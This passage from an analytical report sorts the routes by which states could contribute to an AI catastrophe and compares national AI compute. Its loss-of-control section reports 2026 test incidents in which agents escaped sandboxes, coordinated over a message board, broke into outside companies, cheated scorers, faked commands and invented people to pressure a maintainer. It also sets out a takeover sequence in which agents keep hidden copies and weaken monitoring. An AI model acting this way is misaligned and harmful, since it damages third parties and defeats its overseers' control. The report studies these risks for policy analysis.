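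If he is right, a defence ministry could reach Sears's conclusion from purely national motives, but only if it believed that the technology itself was dangerous and not just the rival's use of it. Aschenbrenner believes that both are dangerous. His critics doubt that a government that had justified its programme by the need to stay ahead of China would use its lead to work on safety, since each month of that work would shorten the lead.

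## By what routes could a state contribute to an AI catastrophe?

How a state's AI resources could lead to a catastrophe is much less clear than how its warheads could. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the dangers by cause: people misuse a system, a system pursues something its makers did not intend, or harm emerges from the way whole societies come to depend on AI. They treat competition and accidents as amplifiers that make all of these worse. For comparing states it is more useful to sort the dangers by what the state does, which gives five routes:

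- A developer on its territory loses control of a system.
- The state uses AI in weapons, cyber operations or nuclear command, and a crisis escalates.
- Models made there help other people to cause mass harm.
- Its competition pushes rivals to cut back on safety.
- It supplies chips, energy or talent to those who build dangerous systems.

A state can be on several of these routes at once, and they need different resources.

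### Losing control of a system

Most of the evidence on loss of control dates from the summer of 2026, when several developers found that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, running commands and using software.

The largest case began at the American company OpenAI. It was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with the other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and agents stuck on these caused most of the trouble. They left messages for each other on an internal server for software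 packages, then used flaws in that server to reach the internet. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. By 19 July agents also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, the agents had a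 method of cheating that worked for every task within four hours. But they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to get information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the attack did not raise their scores. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading and describe these agents as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the main findings.

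Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. They mostly used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An older model carried on after recognising in its reasoning that a target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though it admits that the two are not sharply distinct.

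The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with American models. It ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. No agent broke out of its sandbox, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

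Someone can also lose control of a system in a state that has no leading developer. In AISI's incident, the models came from the United States, but a British agency ran them and chose the settings. Describing this route as "a developer on its territory" is therefore too narrow.

Breaking into a poorly protected company evidently doesn't take much skill. A catastrophe would require a system that could keep running after its operators tried to stop it, obtain computing power, and do physical harm or get people to do it. This presumably takes some minimum level of capability, but nobody knows what that level is. The number of agents matters as well as their skill, because METR found that the OpenAI agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. A state with enough chips to run many copies of a model may therefore be at more risk than one that can run only a few.

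Outsiders would have learned very little about these incidents without the developers' help. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not disclose its part until 21 July. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that AI models under test had entered Indian organisations' systems and read confidential records. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports that none of the victims had detected this and that the AI companies had flagged every case. OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, about seven weeks before the alert that led to the full investigation.

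The number of known incidents is a poor indicator of danger, because a country whose laboratories never published anything would appear to have none. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) lists four developers that have acknowledged such incidents (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic), all of them American. That may be because American companies have the most capable agents, or because they look for incidents and admit to them.

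### How far the incidents are from an existential threat

These incidents did far less damage than a catastrophe would. The agents took credentials and some data in pursuit of test scores, and the companies could stop them by ending the test runs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). In Anthropic's cases, no model copied itself out of the test environment.

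Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Earlier cases typically involved one agent editing a test or reading an answer file. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated on projects that outlasted individual runs, and some gave up their own tasks for the group. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked commands. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able, within six months, to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company.

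Readers of the essay asked how a takeover would happen. One listed possibilities from biological weapons to a coup by robots and thought most of them would not be available in six months. But Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the hidden copy, and she thinks a takeover could follow later. Her "more than 50%" is hard to use as a measurement because nobody knows what a takeover would require, or therefore how much of the distance is left. Her account of what changed in half a year is better evidence because METR has documented it.

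### What 272 experts expected

The other routes have no comparable record of incidents, so assessing them depends more on expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously and give their reasons, read the other responses, and may then revise their answers. All three rounds took place in late 2025, so the incidents of 2026 did not influence the results. For each risk in their own field, experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

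If companies and governments carry on as they are, the panel puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics. All three have an average severity of 3.49. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the chances would fall to about 12, 12 and 7 percent. For AI misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, countermeasures would lower the chance by about 8 points, to 9 percent.

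These high figures are based on the study's broad definition of a catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial loss, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for harm to about a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Both sets of figures can be right because they are about very different events.

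The differences between the risks are also uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5 percent) includes the averages for the other two. The figures can't be added together, since a single disaster might count under several headings. The panel rated risks, not countries, so the study can help decide how much attention each route deserves but not which states are taking it.

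### Weapons, cyber operations and nuclear command

AI can make the end of civilisation more likely without being able to cause it alone. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) defines a "risk factor" as anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or weakens the ability to respond to one, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which most people might survive but which makes the use of nuclear or biological weapons much more likely. The paper hypothesises that existing AI can also act as a risk factor.

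A state's use of AI could lead to accidental nuclear war. An AI system interpreting radar and satellite data might mistake an exercise for an attack, or an AI agent on a cyber operation might accidentally enter a network that the other side also uses to command its nuclear forces. The other government would be unable to tell a mistake from the start of a war and would have perhaps a few minutes to decide how to respond. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. An automated response system, or an officer trained to trust the warning system, might have treated the report as real.

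One can write the danger as a product:

$$P(\text{nuclear war}) = P(\text{crisis}) \times P(\text{escalation} \mid \text{crisis})$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a serious crisis in the next ten years is 20 percent and the chance that it escalates is 1 percent. The chance of a crisis that escalates is then 0.2 percent. If AI raises the chance of escalation to 1.5 percent, the overall risk rises to 0.3 percent, so AI has indirectly added a tenth of a percentage point. AI could also reduce the risk, since better analysis of sensor data might expose a false alarm sooner. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that they do not weigh AI's benefits against its harms.

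A state can contribute to a catastrophe by this route only if it, an ally or an enemy has weapons that could cause one. Any software that then replaces or speeds up a human decision can change the risk, even if it is years behind the frontier. Pakistan and North Korea could therefore both take this route, although neither builds frontier models.

The evidence is thin. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map causal paths they consider plausible but do not measure how likely any of them is. The Delphi study's 21.0 percent covers malware and biological, autonomous and nuclear weapons together, and the nuclear part cannot be separated out. Outsiders can estimate the size of an arsenal and read military doctrine, but they can rarely see the software inside a command system. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons,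 but nobody outside the two governments can check whether humans do.

### Models that help other people to cause mass harm

Some attacks are rare because they take a team of specialists. Grey and Segerie worry that AI could let one motivated person do what used to take a group with considerable resources. The attacker has to obtain a capable model, get past any safeguards, and use the model for the steps he could not manage alone. He still needs materials and a way to carry out the attack.

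India has seen a mild form of this. Besides the incidents that AI companies reported, its cybersecurity agency found criminals using ready-made AI tools to break into companies for money. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the time from first entry to damage fell from days to hours, and that victims who cleaned up incompletely were soon attacked again on a larger scale. The attackers exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as passwords left in public code. These break-ins fall short of mass harm, but they show that people are using such tools against real targets.

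Whether a model is capable enough to make an attacker more dangerous depends on the attacker as much as on the model. A model that only explains what is already in textbooks adds almost nothing to the danger from trained biologists, though it might help a beginner. Testers try to find out whether a model is capable enough to add to the danger, above all for biology and cyberattacks.

A model's availability matters as much as its ability. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and block users, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't recall it. So a state whose best model is a year behind but free to download may contribute more through this route than a state with a better, well-guarded model. Once a sufficiently dangerous model is public, releasing an equally capable one from another country adds little danger.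 Outsiders can observe this route fairly well because they can test open-weight models themselves, but they depend on developers for access to closed ones.

### Competition that pushes rivals to cut safety

A state can also add to the danger by making another state hurry. Suppose that State A works alone, tests its systems thoroughly, and has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. State B then starts a project of its own. Both now cut their testing short, and the chance for each rises to 3 percent. If the two chances are otherwise independent, the total is

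$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^2 \approx 5.9\%$$

B's arrival has added 4.9 percentage points to the total, although its own project carries a risk of only 3 percent.

A state responds to what it believes about a rival's AI progress. A government can therefore speed up a rival by exaggerating its own progress, even if it has built nothing. A strong programme kept secret may have no such effect until someone finds out about it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen similarly argue that Western fears of China's rise, even if mistaken, could feed a sense of an arms race, which discourages both cooperation and precautions. This route has no fixed minimum capability, but it is open only to the few states that are believable competitors.

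In the Delphi study, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition falls by more than half with pragmatic countermeasures, a larger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities or weapons. The experts may think this danger is comparatively easy to reduce, but the study cannot establish that as the reason. The category also covers races between companies, which can happen within one state. OpenAI, for example, competes with Anthropic and Google, so it would still face much of the same pressure if every foreign programme stopped.

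Competitive pressure does not always keep a company from slowing down. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated the model most responsible and delayed the training of its most advanced systems, although its competitors were free to continue. A serious scare was apparently enough to cause a delay, but the episode is weaker evidence of what a company would do if it saw only a possible danger and had a rival close behind.

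Outsiders can track budgets, official deadlines, the repeal of safety rules and the time companies spend on tests. Why a company shortened its tests is much harder to establish, because its managers may cite China in public when their actual concern is a domestic competitor.

### Supplying those who build

Many states without a leading developer provide something that developers need. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries such as India and Singapore could matter more than most work on AI governance assumes. They might host the supercomputers or data centres on which someone trains a dangerous system, or their programmers might adapt an open-weight model into one. Their workers might also supply human feedback, the ratings of a model's answers that many developers use in training. By the time of the paper, India had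 built 18 supercomputers through its national programme. Owning a supercomputer does not mean that a state could train a frontier model, because that depends on how much computing power the machine has.

Even a small supply of chips or skilled engineers helps AI developers a little, so almost every trading nation contributes in this way. It is more useful to ask whether a developer could replace the supplier. A developer that lost the workers in one country who rate its models' outputs could probably hire others within months, but it could not find an equal replacement for the Taiwanese foundry that makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Taiwan could therefore be necessary for a catastrophe that it did not help plan and could not cause alone.

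The Delphi panel assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers and governments, and comparatively little to the providers of computing power and data. That is a reasonable view of who should act first, since the same chips also run weather forecasts and hospital software, but a supplier that deserves little blame may still be able to stop a project. Supplying inputs is the easiest of the five routes to observe, because chip factories, data centres and power stations are large and trade statistics cover much of what passes between countries. Rented computing power and remote workers leave fewer traces.

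### The five routes side by side

| Route | What it takes | Minimum, or does every addition count? | Which states could take it | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control | Agents that can evade controls and keep running | A minimum at an unknown level; above it, more copies add risk | States where anyone develops, tests or runs frontier models | Little, unless developers or victims report it |
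| War and nuclear command | Weapons of mass destruction, with AI in warning, targeting or cyber operations | A minimum for the weapons; after that each use of AI can raise or lower the risk | Nuclear-armed states, and states that could draw them into a war | Arsenals and doctrine, but hardly any of the software |
| Helping others to mass harm | A model that helps with steps attackers cannot manage alone | A minimum that depends on the attacker's own skill | States with capable open-weight models or badly protected closed ones | A good deal for open-weight models, less for closed ones |
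| Pushing rivals to cut safety | A programme that rivals take seriously | No fixed minimum; the rivals' beliefs matter most | The leading states and believable challengers | Budgets, deadlines and testing times, but rarely the reasons |
| Supplying builders | Chips, energy, data centres or skilled people | Every addition counts, most of all where buyers have no alternative | Many states, including some with no frontier developer | Factories, data centres and trade |

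### Is there a path to extinction?

Nobody has demonstrated a path from present AI systems to human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, and his colleagues examined whether AI could cause it through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he argues that it would not be easy. People live on every continent and in very different conditions, and the last survivors would be the hardest to reach. Even the worst nuclear winter in the models described earlier would leave more than a billion people alive. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's report finds AI unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. AI could still do great damage if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let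 it make decisions.

The incidents of 2026 do not refute this. The agents that broke into a data company did not show that they could run a weapons laboratory, and they depended throughout on computers that people could switch off. A sceptic can also point out that the Delphi panel was not asked about extinction.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply to RAND from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, argues that the difficulty of killing everyone matters only while people can fight back. It argues that past genocides needed little technology once the killers controlled a territory, and that an AI in permanent control would have no reason to hurry. The disagreement is then less about pathogens and warheads than about whether AI could take and keep control, which the reply assumes and sceptics doubt.

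Cotra describes a possible sequence of five steps: (1) AI agents keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company; (2) they recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring; (3) they come to control the company's work as people hand over more of it; (4) governments and armies come to depend on their systems; and (5) they seize power. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent per step the chance is about 3 percent, and at 20 percent it is about 0.03 percent. Careful people can therefore reach estimates that differ a thousandfold without making any error in logic. So far, the evidence bears mostly on the first step.

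RAND's conditions also include things that people might do voluntarily. A government that connects AI to its nuclear forces and shortens the time for human review gives the AI access and decision-making authority that it would otherwise have to seize. Vermeer's argument about the last survivors does not rule out a lasting collapse, which would also be existential. Until someone shows how the later steps would work, a strict reader of Sears should conclude that no state meets his standard through its AI alone. That reader would still want to know which states could help cause a pandemic that kills fifty million people.

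## Which states have the computing power?

Most comparisons of states' AI resources begin with compute, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of it and analysts can count it. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, quote researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing as saying "No chip, no AI." They explain that chips are physical objects in buildings and only a few companies supply them, whereas data are hard to track and researchers take years to train.

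Chips are also expensive, so large purchases show up in company accounts. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had capital expenditures of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), and much of this went into AI data centres.

Compute is only an input to AI capability, however. A state with a million chips may use them for other purposes, such as recommending videos, and one with a tenth as many may have better engineers. Counting chips can show which states could attempt a training run of a given size, but measuring what the resulting models can do requires separate tests.

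### Where a chip stands, and who owns, rents and makes it

One chip can involve four states. A Taiwanese foundry might make it, an American company might buy it and install it in Malaysia, and a Chinese developer might rent it over the internet. A count by location assigns the chip to Malaysia, a count by owner to the United States, and a count by user to China.

Which state to count as having the chip's computing power depends on the danger being assessed. The Chinese developer could train a model on the chip while its contract lasts. Malaysia could inspect the building or cut its electricity, the American owner could end the contract, and Taiwan could refuse to make the next chip. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a data centre built by Microsoft in Kenya would still be largely foreign-run, although Kenya could tax and regulate it. How far a government can legally control its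 companies' data centres abroad is a separate question.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, keeps separate datasets on the owners, users and locations of computing power. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts chips sold to companies based in China as Chinese but leaves out smuggled chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* adds that the Chinese total also excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five American-owned developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI), so it cannot show what computing power Chinese developers use.

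### The United States and China

The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI estimates that the world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The figures come from revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others.

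The newest split by state comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022. It found 72 percent of the computing power in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Customs records suit this purpose because most chips cross a border before anyone uses them. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

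The American share of new computing power is growing. It was 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, so the average chip there was about half as powerful as the world average.

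Other datasets give similar shares, although they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power by destination, from customs and production data | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Large computing clusters that researchers could identify, by location | 2025 | about 75% | 14% |
| Chips by owner | end of 2025 for the United States | at least 71% | about 11% |

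The figure of at least 71 percent is the share of five American companies alone, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese figure in the same row comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures the chips by power consumption.

The cluster data have the weakest coverage. *Compute Power by Geography*, from the anonymous site Visuals for Humans, uses only 482 clusters from Epoch AI's list because others lacked a confirmed location or performance. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the dataset's Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its infrastructure.

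Policy papers often repeat a claim that also comes from these cluster data. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, begins by stating that the United States and China have ninety percent of the computing power needed for frontier AI. Its footnote cites a short analysis of where clusters of GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, are located. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published that analysis at Epoch AI in June 2025. The Carnegie paper's shares for 2025, about 75 and 14 percent, add up to roughly the same number.

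So the claim is about known clusters in 2025, but CNAS was still applying it to computing power in general in August 2026. The newer customs estimate gives the two countries a combined 82 percent, which leaves almost twice as much for everyone else as the claim does. Smuggled chips may explain some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates (median) that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, almost 4 percent of the world total. If the customs estimate wrongly assigns all of them to other countries, the two-country share should be about 86 percent. With or without that correction, two states have most of the world's AI chips.

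China's total is much less certain. Ten percent of 17.1 million would be 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, first added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million. A second author separately estimated how much computing the country's chatbots, surveillance systems, recommendation algorithms and training runs need, and got 2.8 million.

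The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The second estimate starts from about 558,000 H100-equivalents in use and assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. The author considers that whole range plausible. ChinaTalk admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

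### Europe, the Gulf, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia

Data on other states are patchier. The European Union had less than 5 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They find that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than the one site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. In Epoch AI's 2025 ranking, as reported in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, Norway and Japan follow the EU. Norway ranks high because chips are counted by location, though a foreign company may well be using them.

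Estimates for the Gulf states can be badly wrong. Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, ranks the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. That is more computing power than Stanford HAI found in the whole world at the end of 2025, and each chip would have to equal 122 H100s, which no chip does. The figure evidently includes data centres that don't exist yet. The government cloud in Abu Dhabi is better documented, and CNAS lists it as operational with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each Blackwell has a little over twice the computing speed of an H100, so the cloud is equivalent to about 9,000 H100s, and the UAE as a whole has more.

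According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips as of June 2026. But its companies do train models. A consortium led by SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days to train A.X K1, a model with government funding.

India's and Russia's computing power is even harder to estimate. Stanford HAI counts 251 data centres in Russia, 222 in Japan and 153 in India, but it also counts more in Germany (529) than in China (449). The count includes every kind of data centre, and each may hold anything from a bank's records to a large AI cluster, so it is nearly useless for judging which states could train a frontier model.

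### Enough chips for which model?

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In a long training run it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips, so 40 percent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. In 100 days, one chip then performs

$$10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 100 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.46 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. The estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Dividing by the output of one chip gives

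$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{3.46 \times 10^{21}} \approx 5{,}800 \qquad \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{3.46 \times 10^{21}} \approx 145{,}000$$

The two numbers are not thresholds for a catastrophe, but they are useful because developers have already carried out runs of about these sizes.

These figures are also rough. Leading American developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch AI infers it from the hardware or the model's design, and sometimes only from the model's test scores. If the true figure for Grok 4 is between half and double the estimate, the run needs between 72,000 and 290,000 chips. A longer run needs fewer chips, so a government willing to wait 300 days would need only about 48,000.

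The figure of 145,000 H100-equivalents is less than 1 percent of the world total, and 5,800 is about one three-thousandth. The United States has around 12 million, if we apply its 72 percent share to the total for the end of 2025. A single American data centre, OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in roughly two months. Google alone holds 4.3 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and more than ChinaTalk's central estimates for the whole of China.

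All the estimates above also put China's total far above 145,000, so their uncertainty makes no difference here. Whether one developer can use enough chips together matters more. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Training across several sites is possible but harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

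The Korean model shows how far a state can be from the larger of the two runs and still train a model from scratch. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A.X K1 uses 33 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took

$$6 \times 33 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{13} \approx 2 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

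This is a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4 and less than half a percent of the one for Grok 4.

| State | Evidence | 5,800 H100-equivalents? | 145,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 12 million | Yes | Yes, even at single sites |
| China | About 1.7 to 2.8 million on central estimates | Yes | Yes in total |
| UAE | About 9,000 in one government project | Yes | Unclear |
| EU members | Under 5% of known capacity between them | The larger members, almost certainly | Perhaps together |
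| Japan | Behind the EU and Norway in known clusters | Probably | Unclear |
| South Korea | A training run on up to 1,536 chips | Probably | No sign of it |
| India, Russia | No reliable total | Unclear | No sign of it |

A government that wanted 145,000 of these chips for its own project would have to take them from companies that are already using them, or buy more. So far, only the United States and China have used compute on a large scale to train frontier models. According to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

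### What other governments plan to build

Many governments outside these two countries now pay for "sovereign AI", meaning AI infrastructure, models or data under national control. CNAS tracked 185 such projects up to June 2026, and 59 percent of them include infrastructure. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

Investment is far more concentrated among countries than projects are. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 percent. The other countries' totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars each. Assuming a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, 5,800 chips would cost $232 million and 145,000 would cost $5.8 billion. A typical government on the list could buy the 5,800 chips needed for a training run the size of GPT-4's, but only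 the biggest spenders could afford the 145,000 needed for the larger run.

Renting chips is cheaper than buying them. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, renting 5,800 chips for 100 days would cost about $42 million, and renting 145,000 would cost about $1 billion. A government with that much money would still have to find a cloud company willing to rent out so many chips at once, and most of the companies that could are American.

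CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) leaves out the United States and China, and an infrastructure project with a disclosed budget needs only $2 million of public money to qualify. Announced projects may never be built, and the investment totals mix early promises with money already spent. Adding up the projects would therefore overstate what these states can use today. But the index also leaves out most of their private companies' data centres.

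Countries also differ in how quickly they build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data centre takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE figure excludes delays from the war in Iran. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its programme for large AI data centres, but construction had not begun a year later.

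Most sovereign AI projects also rely on American technology. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects, and CNAS doubts that any such project outside China could do without American technology in the near term. A government that owns its data centre can still depend on Washington for the next generation of chips.

### The threshold falls

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less training compute, for example with better model designs, cleaner data or more effective training methods. If this efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, the number of chips needed after $t$ years is

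$$N_t = \frac{N_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

For the Grok 4 run, with $N_0$ at about 145,000, this gives:

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 72,000 | 36,000 | 18,000 |
| Threefold | 48,000 | 16,000 | 5,400 |
| Sixfold | 24,000 | 4,000 | 670 |

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a state that can train GPT-4 today could match Grok 4 in three years without buying more chips. If it becomes six times as efficient each year, a university or medium-sized company could do the same, and comparing states by their chips would be of little use for models of that size.

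The spread in the last column is so wide because a moderate disagreement about the yearly rate compounds. Researchers can't observe the rate directly, so they estimate how much compute older and newer models with equal performance took. The result depends on which models and tests they choose. As an example of what better data can do, Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think, an American open-weight model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But parameters are not the same as training compute, and one of those benchmarks is a mathematics competition for school pupils. A model can do well on such tests and be much weaker at long, unfamiliar tasks.

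Some of the savings are available only to developers that are behind. A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is called distillation, and it usually takes far less compute than reaching the same ability independently. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the American research firm Rhodium Group, lists distillation as one way Chinese developers partly make up for their shortage of chips. Distillation works only after someone else has built the stronger model and given others access to it. Other savings depend on methods that leading companies keep secret, so a state may have to wait longer for them than the table suggests.

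One objection is that the leaders are advancing too. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the leaders' largest training runs grew at the same rate for three years, they would be about 16 times as large, and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would make each operation 27 times as effective. The leaders would then have the equivalent of more than 400 times today's training compute, and a state that had just caught up with Grok 4 would be far behind.

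This objection is strong for a contest between two states, because the weaker side's model may be useless against a rival with much better defences. It is less strong for a threat to humanity, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after other countries have trained better ones. Those better models might help find the attacker or develop a vaccine, so assessing the threat also requires examining how well defences keep up, which can't be determined by counting chips.

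H100-equivalents are also becoming a less reliable unit. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which doesn't measure their memory or how quickly they exchange data. Both matter a good deal for running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity for running agents is probably the better guide to the danger that many copies of an agent escape control together.

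### Export controls and Chinese chips

American chip designers rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and on a few other foreign companies. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The fast memory that AI chips need, called high-bandwidth memory, comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

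The US government has used this concentration to restrict China's supply of chips, and Rhodium Group finds that the export controls keep China's total computing power substantially below America's. Some chips still get through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, and Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

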